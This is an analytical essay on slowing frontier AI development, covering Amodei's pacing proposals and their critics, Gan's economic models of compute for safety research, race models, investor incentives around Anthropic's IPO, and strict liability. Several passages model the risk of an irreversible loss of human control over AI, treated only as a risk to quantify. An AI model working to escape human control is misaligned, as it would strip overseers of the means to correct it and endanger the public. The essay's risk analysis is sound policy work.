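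The 1% in the example allows a high total risk. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for eighteen months, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. The AI Futures Project accepts such a high figure because it guesses that the risk at full speed would be 75%, and that the United States could reduce it only to about 40% while staying ahead of China. Wasil and colleagues' limit for the risk of losing control of an AI system was much lower, at 1 in 100,000.

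In August the group considered a well-run risk limit the best of the four. By December it preferred limits on research compute for now. Lifland disagrees with Amodei on this point because Amodei's fifth principle relies on officials judging whether safety has kept up with capabilities.

### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who was the White House's AI czar until March, opposes Amodei's plans. He told CBS News in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to slow down, they should do so without asking the government to suspend antitrust law so they could "form a cartel", or to set up an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

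Sacks called the November outline "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape for their own benefit. He wrote that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but the many firms that build small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen note the usual reply that small models are dangerous too, especially if people can download and modify them. Regulating small models for that reason would increase the costs Sacks objects to.

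A better reply to Sacks's objection is that the law could exempt small companies. Anthropic's plan from June would cover only large developers, so a startup that adapts a small model for an insurance company would pay nothing. The waiting period would also hurt the leading developers most, because they couldn't use their best models for research. The objection still partly applies to a new company trying to reach the frontier, which would have to pay for the same audits as Anthropic with far less revenue.

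His alternatives also have problems. Companies that agree to slow down together could break antitrust law, and Anthropic's delay suggests that a company slowing down alone gains the public little time. Amodei wants to keep liability but doesn't think it is enough, and Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A court can make a developer pay only after somebody has been harmed, and no developer could pay for a catastrophe.

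The media scholar Dave Karpf wants more regulation than Sacks does but shares his suspicion of Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise its promises when they became inconvenient. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic sold the shares in November, less than two weeks before the second essay.

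Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for $80,000 will eventually apply for a job there, and may hesitate to annoy a future employer. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money may come from investors in the company.

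Amodei's November outline addresses part of this criticism, because a law would give evaluators access that Anthropic could not withdraw. The law would not settle who pays the evaluators, though a compulsory levy could. Karpf also wants existing agencies to do more. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who believes the commission could use its present powers much more aggressively to hold AI companies liable for harm.

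### Whether the plans would slow AI enough

Mowshowitz supports several of Amodei's proposals but objects to the strategy behind them. Anthropic tries to lead the industry in both capabilities and safety, in the hope that rivals will copy its precautions. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz thinks this works to some extent, but that the same competition pushes rivals to build more powerful models sooner. He also considers the standard Anthropic sets "woefully inadequate".

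A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic by arguing that if AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when somebody else does, Anthropic makes things worse by stopping alone. The figures are invented, and the conclusion depends entirely on them. Any developer can also believe that it is the careful one, and if they all do, none will stop.

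Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to go further than Amodei. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees think it is no longer safe to release the strongest models the companies use internally, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

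Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. He believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so slowing down in one country would not be enough. If the negotiations failed, he would restart development but go as slowly as possible without losing to China.

Amodei's plan may fall short of his goal of an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the 60-day wait to the AI Futures Project's simulation and found that it delayed superintelligence by about four months.

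## What economic models say about paying for safety research

Extra time before AI reaches critical capabilities reduces the danger only if somebody uses it to make AI safer. In 2026 Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published mathematical models of this problem. They also address who should give up the compute that safety research needs. Many of the numbers are guesses, but the models show which guesses affect the results most.

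### A lab with three uses for its chips

Gan's basic model follows a single frontier lab. A share *i* of its compute serves customers, a share *x* goes to capability research and a share *s* to safety research:

*i* + *x* + *s* = 1

The lab can therefore expand safety research only by taking chips from customers or from capability research. Without regulation, it gives 45% of its compute to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research.

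The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning to when AI surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Progress accelerates because the lab's compute doubles every six months and better AI does research faster.

More compute for capability research speeds up progress, but less than proportionally. If *K* is the lab's total compute, the pace at any given level of capability is proportional to (*xK*)^*ε*, where *ε* is below one. Gan's main case sets *ε* at one half, so a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. A 30% cut in compute for capability research slows progress by about 16%, since √0.7 is about 0.84. A lab that met a one-third safety share by moving money within its research budget might make a cut of roughly that size. In this model, the cut would extend the 18 months to about 20, because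 the growing supply of chips makes up for part of the loss.

### Why slowing down alone adds risk

The catastrophe in these models is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan divides the risk into two parts. **State risk** comes from having a model of a certain capability in use, and it grows with every month the lab spends at that level. **Step risk** comes from each advance to a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far the lab advances, not how long that takes.

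Suppose a lab spends four months with a version of Heron that carries a state risk of 0.5% a month, then trains a stronger version at a step risk of 3%. The state risk adds up to about 2%, so the total is about 5%. At half the pace, the lab spends eight months with the first version, which doubles the state risk to about 4% and leaves the step risk at 3%. The total is then about 7%, so the delay reduces the overall risk only if safety research cuts that total by more than two sevenths.

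The same holds for the whole path. If capability *F* runs from 0 to 1 and the lab advances at pace *v*, the total risk before any safety research is

∫ *h*(*F*)/*v*(*F*) d*F* + ∫ *k*(*F*) d*F*

where *h* is the state risk per month and *k* the step risk per unit of progress. A slower pace increases the first term, but *v* does not appear in the second. (These totals are cumulative hazards. A total of *H* means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), which is close to *H* when *H* is small.)

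Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both kinds of risk. Gan assumes that a month of research at the usual 5% share of compute removes 8.3% of all later risk. The knowledge lasts, so early work also protects against models the lab has not yet built. Adding compute brings diminishing returns, because half of the learning comes from watching models the lab has already released, which needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows only with the square root of the safety share. Putting every chip into safety research, twenty times the usual amount, would make learning only about 2.7 times as fast.

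Slowing development could increase the risk of catastrophe if safety research achieved nothing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) tests a rule that gives safety research 25% of compute and capability research 7.7%, similar to the minimum shares the AI Futures Project suggested. Under this rule, development would take 30 months instead of 18. If the safety research was worthless, the probability of catastrophe would rise by 5.4 percentage points from 75%.

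A complete pause works somewhat differently because compute keeps growing while the lab waits. The lab later passes through the most dangerous levels faster and spends less time exposed to them. In the model, a year's pause at the beginning therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything, but a pause that begins after about month 13 raises it. The benefit of an early pause depends on the assumption that a fast advance carries no more step risk than a slow one, which many people who worry about a sudden jump in capabilities would dispute.

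### Who should give up the compute

Gan's other paper, on allocating compute, models a regulator that tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe while limiting customers' losses. In the main case, customers may lose up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. No capability may be delayed by more than a year, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the lab.

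Moving compute from customers to safety research gives customers less service for a while but doesn't delay new capabilities. Moving it from capability research delays better models. It also delays the point when the lab finishes that research and can use the chips to serve customers. But the delay gives safety researchers more time before AI reaches each dangerous level of capability. In the main case, a unit of compute moved to safety from capability research cuts 25% more risk than a unit moved from customers.

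The best source of compute for extra safety research depends on how much compute customers can use once the lab has finished. If their share would then exceed 63.5%, delay would hurt them so much that all the compute for the extra research should come from their current share. Below 63.5%, some should come from capability research too. Customers' share would rise from 45% to 95%, well above the threshold, if they could use all the freed chips, but would stay at 45% if they could use none.

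| Policy in the model | Safety share of compute | Longest delay | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | None | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant share | 14.8% | None | 58% |
| Customers pay, most of it early | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | None | 51% |
| Capability research also pays, if customers cannot use freed chips | Highest early on | About two weeks | 50% |

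Safety research works best early, when nearly all the risk is still to come and the knowledge can help reduce it. Early research also takes less away from customers, because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models at the start. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same early spending cuts it to 14%.

The probability falls from 75% to 51% without any delay to capabilities. At this level of spending, letting the regulator slow capability research as well lowers it by less than one more percentage point. A safety budget would therefore satisfy people who want it mainly for the research it funds, but give almost nothing to those who hope it will slow AI down. Slowing matters more when the regulator can ask customers for greater sacrifices. At six times the service limit, those sacrifices alone could lower the probability to 30%, and cuts to capability research would lower it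 further, to between 15% and 21%.

The answer also depends on how the lab already divides its compute. When capability research takes more than 64%, it should contribute compute no matter how many chips customers could use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, which suggests that Anthropic should take the compute from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%. Capability research should also contribute more if customers gain little from each additional chip at the end, because they then lose less from delay.

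A regulator would probably have to set the shares before knowing how well safety research works. In Gan's tests, this uncertainty raises the risk by at most 0.15 points at the main service limit, as long as safety work does not also make models more capable. If it does, a fixed rule can leave the risk up to 5.9 points higher than it would be under a regulator with full information. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one example of safety work that also makes models more capable.

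### Repeating the same path a year late

Because compute grows so quickly, a lab that starts late can do the same research with a much smaller share of its chips. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute today, uses 50 for capability research, and quadruples its compute in a year. If it waits a year to start, the same 50 units are only an eighth of its 400. Six months into the work, the lab that started on time would use 100 of its 200 units, and the late lab would use 100 of its 800, again an eighth. The late lab can reach every milestone exactly a year later while leaving seven eighths of its compute for safety research and customers.

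The developer has to keep capability research to that eighth of its compute, though. If it went back to half, it would catch up quickly, and a year's pause at the start would delay the final milestone by only about five months. A regulator that wants a full year's delay must therefore also limit research after the pause.

Gan also uses the model to find the best time for a one-year pause, in which the lab moves its capability compute to safety research and then resumes its original path. In the main case, pausing right at the start works best and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. A pause that begins after about month 17 does more harm than good, because the AI model in use is already dangerous and there is little later risk to prevent.

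The lab should pause at once even if safety research tripled in productivity as models improved. One could object that this is too early, as Amodei did to a pause in 2023, but the lab should wait only if much of the early knowledge also became useless for later models. If half of it did, the best pause would begin in about month nine and leave a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

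### Promising both a risk limit and a deadline

A regulator might want to promise that risk will stay below a set limit and that no capability will be delayed by more than a year. Gan sets the risk limit at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or just under 5% a month for all three combined. The limit for each company is close to the AI Futures Project's example of 1% a month.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk alone would be about 57 times the limit, so safety research would have to halve it nearly six times. Under Gan's assumptions, each halving takes 2.9 months with every chip used for safety research, so the total is 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the 18 at full speed plus the extra year.

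Those 2.9 months are a guess, however. If safety research is half as productive, the work takes more than 34 months and the regulator must break one of its promises. Pausing, slowing down or reordering the research does not help, because the lab still needs the same knowledge and cannot produce it any faster. The regulator cannot keep both promises if productivity is below 57% of Gan's figure. It therefore cannot guarantee them without good evidence that a month of safety research achieves at least a certain amount, and nobody has measured this.

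Reaching 57% of the assumed productivity does not guarantee that a plan would work, because the calculation behind that figure leaves no chips for building the models. Gan's practical plan devotes the first year entirely to safety research, then repeats the original path with an eighth of the compute and uses the rest for safety. This plan fulfils both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed figure. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's calculations do not show whether any plan would work.

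At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe. But customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. The company would also need somebody to pay its bills during that time, but the model leaves out money. If the regulator had enough evidence to rule out productivity below the assumed level, a plan of this kind could keep the promise while customers lost as little as 4.1% of the five-year value.

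Without such evidence, the regulator has to decide whether to accept more risk or slower development if safety research is less productive than expected. Fixed shares of compute, such as a minimum safety share, keep development on schedule but leave the public with more risk. A risk limit, which works like an approval condition, delays development. If safety research were a quarter as productive as assumed, the limit would delay some capabilities by 52 months. It would also make a catastrophe about 20 percentage points more likely than at full speed, because the lab would face a lower monthly risk for many more months.

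### Where the numbers come from

Gan took the AI Futures Project's central figures: 18 months at full speed, a 75% probability of catastrophe, 40% under a well-run risk limit, and a year for a rival to catch up. These are the group's judgements, not measurements. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would cut the probability from 75% to 40%, which assumes that a year of safety research achieves a great deal. If the pause cut the probability only to 50%, the early spending that lowered it to 51% under Gan's assumption would lower it only to 58%.

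Many people also think the initial risk is smaller. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. The same spending would reduce a 10% risk to about 5%.

Another assumption is that the danger ends after the 18 months, perhaps because a very capable AI that is still under control could help make its successors safe. In one version where the danger continues, a fixed rule with the same service limit leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe. The outcome depends heavily on both how productive safety research is and whether there is a safe point at which to stop.

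Both papers also model the regulation of a single lab and assume that it complies. A rival is included only as the reason for the deadline and never reacts to what the lab does.

### Several labs in a race

A third paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models three competing labs that each hope to win a commercial prize by finishing early. A catastrophe at any of them would ruin all three, but each lab counts only the part of the risk it would bear itself. They race through the 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If they could agree on the pace that was best for them as a group, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 6%. Capability research would nearly stop at that pace, with less than 0.1% of compute going to it. If delay were limited to a year, the best common rule would still leave a 47% probability of catastrophe.

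In the model, requiring every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety lowers the probability only from 75% to about 54%. The labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, which leaves none for customers. Real developers would probably not go that far, because they need revenue from customers, which the model omits. They would still have a reason to protect their research by taking the compute for safety from other uses. The AI Futures Project's proposal limits this response by also reserving compute for customers.

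Companies might sometimes slow down without government help. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms and a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate as safety research advances. Once either firm passes the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Equally advanced firms both pause if they are only slightly above the threshold, but they race if they are far above it, because going further then adds less risk and safety research would take a long time to catch up. Voluntary restraint is therefore most likely to work early.

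*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. In the model, each firm puts a larger share into speed when more firms are racing, which makes a catastrophe more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from AGI on average. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

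Restricting resources such as chips always slows the race in this model, but it can also make the race less safe. When there are few firms and each expects to gain from AGI, extra resources let them do more safety research alongside their capability research, and losing resources leads them to do less. To use invented figures, a firm with 100 units might spend 70 on speed and 30 on safety. If a tax took 20 units, the firm might cut speed to 65 and safety to 15, and reach AGI later with a more dangerous system. Above the critical number of firms, fewer resources mean less risk.

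Frontier AI has few leading developers, but whether that is above or below the critical number depends on how much firms expect to gain and how great the danger is. A rule that reserves existing compute for safety at least avoids shrinking the total. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation or a cautious public AI project can sometimes help.

The two competition models differ on what happens when one firm slows down alone. According to UChicago Harris, competitors should slow down too if the firm's commitment is credible. In Gan's model, rivals only partly match the slowdown, and they may speed up if the prize is small enough. In both models, firms have a selfish reason to want a rule that binds everyone, so a developer's support for regulation does not show that it is acting for the public or that it wants to shut out competitors.

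### How much the risk is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much society as a whole should spend, which none of the models above shows. The Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value that American policymakers put on saving a life, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual economic output per person. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 5% of output. Most of the scenarios in Jones's full model justify spending at least 1% of output a year, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

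Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. But governments had some idea of how to slow the spread of a virus, and it is less clear how much spending on the same scale would reduce the risk from AI. If the money removed only half of a 1% risk, it would be worth half as much as if it removed all of it, and if it removed none, the right amount to spend would be zero.

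One per cent of American output is about $300 billion a year, more than thirteen times Anthropic's annualized spending on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Even if every frontier developer spent a third of its research budget on safety, the total would probably be well below $300 billion. Society could have good reason to pay for much more safety research than developers can fund, if researchers could use the money well.

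According to Gan, Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. The tax would work like a levy, using chips as a convenient measure of each company's activity. In a market with few firms, though, it might also lead developers to cut their own safety work, and the research it funded would have to make up for those cuts before adding to the total.

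## Whether paying for risk work curbs the expectation of quick profit

In the models of competition, developers hurry because their rivals do. Another argument blames investors, and predicts that compulsory risk work would make them more patient. It has four premises:

1. Investors in AI developers expect early returns.
2. That expectation leads developers to skip or shorten risk work.
3. A compulsory cost or wait would lower the returns or postpone them.
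4. Investors would then accept slower and more careful development.

### What investors expect

Anthropic is the easiest developer to check, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, but growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The valuation reported before the sale, close to $1 trillion, was about fifteen times its annualized revenue of $68 billion. At that price, buyers are betting that Anthropic will be far larger in several years, so they seem to want fast growth more than quick profit.

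Release dates still matter, because customers can switch to a rival with a better model. But some of the pressure on Anthropic to grow comes from its commitments to suppliers. The company has committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for it, even if its shareholders are patient.

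Other developers depend on investors in different ways. OpenAI is still privately owned, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected it to go public in 2027. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which can fund it from advertising and needs no AI investors. Google has still kept pace with the others, so impatient investors can't be the whole reason for the rush.

### Whether investors cause the haste

*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, contrasts the 14 days Anthropic waits before using a new model to help build the next one with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended. It attributes the gap partly to investor pressure to release models, while Amodei said Anthropic would otherwise lose ground to its rivals. Giving investors less power over a company should make it more careful if their pressure is the problem, but if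 the problem is competition, it would take a rule that binds all the rivals.

Anthropic has limited its investors' power to an unusual degree. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares, describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore cannot vote out the management for missing a release date.

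Even so, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone and that it expected to lose to its rivals unless it built AI that improves itself. If a company with this much protection from its shareholders still feels unable to wait, competition is probably stronger than shareholder pressure. Shareholders have some indirect influence, because a company that wants to raise more money needs a good share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public benefit duty could lead some investors to value the shares less highly.

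The duty also leaves the company wide discretion over what counts as a benefit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test would come when pursuing the public benefit became costly (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026)).

Shareholders who want more caution don't have much power either. Sharma (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that outside investors can enforce the trust's terms in court only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year. Sharma, who works on AI standards, proposes that boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay before approving any launch. They would ask which computing bills continue, what the company owes its customers, and what happens to executives' pay. A company that has not set aside money for a delay will find it hard to agree to one when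 its safety team asks.

Anthropic could afford the 90 days. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, more than 23 times its second-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure, and customers would keep paying for its existing models in the meantime. The company has more reason to fear losing those customers than running out of money.

### Waiting alone and waiting together

How much money a developer loses by waiting for a safety review depends heavily on whether its rivals wait too. Suppose a hypothetical model called Heron costs 1,000 to develop and earns 150 a month for ten months, until a rival's better model replaces it. A safety review would take four months.

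| Invented case | Months on sale | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron goes on sale at once | 10 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Only Heron's developer waits | 6 | 900 | −100 |
| Every developer waits | 10 | 1,500, worth about 1,430 | about 430 |
| The developer pays 100 for risk work, with no wait | 10 | 1,500 | 400 |

If Heron alone waits four months, it loses four of its ten months of sales, because the rival's model still arrives on its original date. If everybody waits, the rival is also four months late, so Heron still gets its ten months of sales but receives the money later. At a discount rate of 15% a year, 1,500 received four months late is worth about 1,430 (1,500/1.15^(1/3)).

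Waiting therefore costs a developer 600 if it waits alone, but only about 70 if everybody waits. A common rule removes most of the reward for skipping the review but barely changes total profit. This helps those who want careful development, but it weakens the argument about investors, who would have little reason to change what they expect. If the rule did not cover some rivals, the cost would move back towards 600.

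A compulsory payment works in almost the opposite way. Spending 100 on risk work lowers the profit by a fifth, but each month of earlier release is still worth 150. The developer would also need more than seven months of sales to recover its costs, up from less than seven, which gives it little reason to slow down. Both the minimum safety share and the levy have this weakness as ways to reduce haste.

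A wait imposed on every developer could even raise profits. New models will still appear ten months apart if developers work on the next one during the review. But if the rule stretches the whole development cycle from ten months to fourteen, and customers keep paying the same price for an ageing model, each model earns 2,100 and still costs 1,000. Average profit then rises from 50 a month to about 79. Investors would be happy with slower development, but only because it made them more money. Those higher profits would also lend some support to David Sacks's complaint that the leading developers want to form a cartel.

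A fixed wait also still rewards hurrying through everything before it. A developer that finishes training a month early still gains 150. The incentive changes more if the wait depends on the quality of the risk work. Suppose the reviewer sends back half of all careless assessments, and each rejection costs two months of sales, or 300. If spending an extra 50 on the assessment cuts the chance of rejection to a tenth, the developer avoids an average of 120 in lost sales. Careful work is then the quickest way to market, so even an impatient investor should want the developer to pay for it.

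### Where money goes when testing takes longer

Drug companies have had to test their drugs for decades, so their choices give some idea of whether investors learn to be patient. In *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (2015), Budish, Roin and Williams compared private research on different cancer treatments. Trials for late-stage cancer are relatively short because researchers soon learn whether a drug extends patients' lives. Trials of drugs for early-stage cancer, or of ways to prevent cancer, can take much longer.

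Private companies invest more in drugs that take a short time to complete and less in those that take longer, Williams said in Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds*. Early and late cancers differ in other ways that could affect investment, so Budish and colleagues used several kinds of evidence rather than this comparison alone. They concluded that the distortion was real and that patients had probably lost many years of life because of it.

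The study gives two possible causes. One is short-termism, meaning that companies care too little about distant earnings. The other is that a patent lasts for a fixed time and companies usually file for it before the trials. With a twenty-year patent, a drug that spends five of those years in development has fifteen years of protected sales left, but one that spends fifteen has only five. Even a perfectly patient investor would prefer the first drug, so the study doesn't prove that investors are impatient. But it suggests that long tests won't make them patient, since they can invest in something with a shorter test.

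No patent term limits a frontier model's profits in a comparable way. Its profitable life ends when a better model appears, and a wait that applies to every developer delays the better model too. But the same distortion could arise if the wait differs between products. If general-purpose models have to wait four months and specialised tools don't, some money will move to the tools. A regulator may want that if the tools are safer. It is less likely to want developers to keep their models just below the size at which the rule applies, or to sell a weak model and keep a strong one for their own research.

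Budish and colleagues analyse three remedies: research subsidies, changes to patents, and trial endpoints other than death. A cancer trial might, for example, measure whether tumours shrink, which takes less time than measuring how long patients live. The equivalent for AI would be a test during training that reliably predicted how a model would behave after release. Such a test would shorten the wait without weakening the assessment, but present tests are not good enough.

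### Anthropic's shares in November

Anthropic's shares rose when it announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model. Nolan (2026) reported a rise of roughly 7% at the opening in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and The Straits Times reported a rise of about 8% in early trading, to $98.85. The increase does not necessarily mean that investors had come to value patience.

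The previous week's trading makes that doubtful. On 24 November the shares fell by as much as 13%, for reasons that were not immediately clear (Inquisitr, *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off*, 2026). Other AI companies' shares were falling too (Sunil, *Anthropic shares fall below $83 IPO price as AI stock selloff deepens*, 2026). Anthropic's closed that day at $81.91, below their IPO price of $83 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). If a rise of 8% took them to $98.85, they must have closed at about $91.50 just before the announcement. They had therefore gained around 12% in the days before investors heard of the delay, more than they gained the morning after.

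Besides the delay, Amodei announced that Anthropic was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, and he called for laws that would bind its rivals. Buyers may have welcomed the prospect of those laws, since a delay would hurt Anthropic much less if its rivals had to wait too. Or they may have thought that only a company with a comfortable lead would offer to delay for six weeks. Nolan also mentions rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which the company had not confirmed and some experts doubted.

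Financial economists try to separate such influences with an event study. They calculate the abnormal return, *R* − (*α* + *βR*ₘ), where *R* is the share's return on the day, *R*ₘ is the return of the whole market, and *α* and *β* describe how the share normally moves with the market. Estimating *α* and *β* requires months of prices, and Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks. Even a good estimate for one morning would be weak evidence of how investors react to delays in general. Better evidence would require many announcements from several developers, preferably containing no other news.

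The rise is evidence against the belief that investors will severely punish any delay. But this delay lasted only six weeks, and Anthropic could end it at any time. Investors might react differently to a compulsory six-month delay with an uncertain result.

### Fixed costs and large firms

Sacks also objected that large developers can absorb fixed costs more easily than small firms. Suppose a smaller competitor spends 400 on a model that earns 60 a month for ten months, for a profit of 200. An assessment that costs 100 takes half of that profit, but only a fifth of the 500 that Heron's developer makes. Waiting is also harder on small firms. A company with $131 billion in the bank can pay its staff for four months without a new product, but a startup may have to sell itself.

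Drug trials support the objection, since the largest firms run them more cheaply than smaller ones. A size threshold, like the one in Anthropic's June plan, would exempt most small companies. The model bill in Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) applies only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and capable of catastrophic harm. It leaves out startups, university researchers and businesses that only use such a model.

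A compute threshold would not help a newcomer to the frontier, which would cross it after spending heavily but before earning much revenue. A revenue threshold would help the newcomer, but might leave a dangerous model unassessed because its developer earned too little. It seems better to keep the assessment and change who pays for it. A levy on developers in proportion to their revenue could cover the newcomer's assessment, though the newcomer would still need money to keep operating while it waited for the assessment to finish.

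Protecting large firms might also reduce haste. If weaker competition let Heron sell for twenty months instead of ten, its profit would be 2,000. Waiting alone for four months would still cost 600, but the developer would keep 1,400 instead of making a loss. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms likewise put more into speed when more of them are racing. Customers, however, would probably face higher prices and less choice if competition weakened.

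### Paying after the harm

Strict liability makes a company pay for the damage it causes even if it took reasonable care. Courts already apply it to activities such as blasting. Applying it to AI would put a price on risk without requiring an official to decide how long a developer should wait. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, wants to extend it to frontier AI because victims rarely know enough about a developer's internal work to prove negligence.

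Its bill covers harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, causes $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The harm can build up over twelve months, so the bill, unlike California's S.B. 53, might cover sixty separate attacks on hospitals carried out with Heron's help, if a court found the disruption significant. A developer that lets others download its model's weights would remain liable for five years for harm it could reasonably have foreseen. Contracts that push the cost onto customers would be void.

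Suppose that, for the developer that would have to wait alone, immediate release carries a 4% chance of a disaster costing 20,000, and that four months of risk work would cut the chance to 0.5%. Waiting would then reduce expected damages from 800 to 100. This saving of 700 exceeds the 600 of lost sales, so the developer should now wait even if its rivals don't. No compulsory payment in the earlier example had that effect.

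The calculation changes if the developer would go bankrupt after paying 5,000. Waiting then lowers its expected damages by only 175, from 200 to 25, and still costs 600, so it releases the model at once. Strict liability therefore gives the weakest incentive to the companies with the fewest assets. This is nearly the reverse of the problem with fixed costs, which burden small firms most.

Compulsory insurance could help by turning a possible future bill into a premium the developer must pay now. Insurers would have a reason to ask for good risk mapping before setting the price. But *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that the insurance industry as a whole might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In the worst cases, then, nobody may be able to pay the victims, and the threat of a lawsuit will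 deter developers less than the size of the harm would justify.

Liability is also slow to influence investors who want quick returns. An investor who plans to sell within a year may not care about a disaster in the third year, unless buyers are worried enough to offer less for the shares. Insurance premiums and reviews that a developer must pass before release affect its accounts much earlier.

Strict liability has one advantage over ordinary negligence law for risk mapping. Under negligence law, a company has a reason not to study a danger, because a victim's lawyers can use the resulting documents to show that it knew. Under strict liability, the company owes compensation whether it knew or not, so it has more to gain from finding the fault first. However, the institute's bill would keep negligence claims alongside strict liability, so some developers might still prefer not to put their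 worst findings in writing.

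## The arguments for and against deliberately slowing AI development

Reviews, insurance and liability can make rushing AI development less profitable, but that is an improvement only if AI should be developed more slowly. People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about whether it should, and about what anyone would do with the extra time and what would happen in the meantime.

### Time for safety research

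The main argument for slowing down is that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than the research needed to make it safe. The argument depends on safety work taking time as well as money and chips. That is plausible for at least some of the work, since researchers have to watch how people use a model, and a hospital may need months to replace faulty software. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

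Haste can also lead people to remove existing precautions. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* cites a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car seem overcautious compared with competitors' cars.

But developers may not spend the extra time on safety. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving AI models during the company's six-week delay. In Gan's models, a slower pace raised the risk when safety research achieved nothing.

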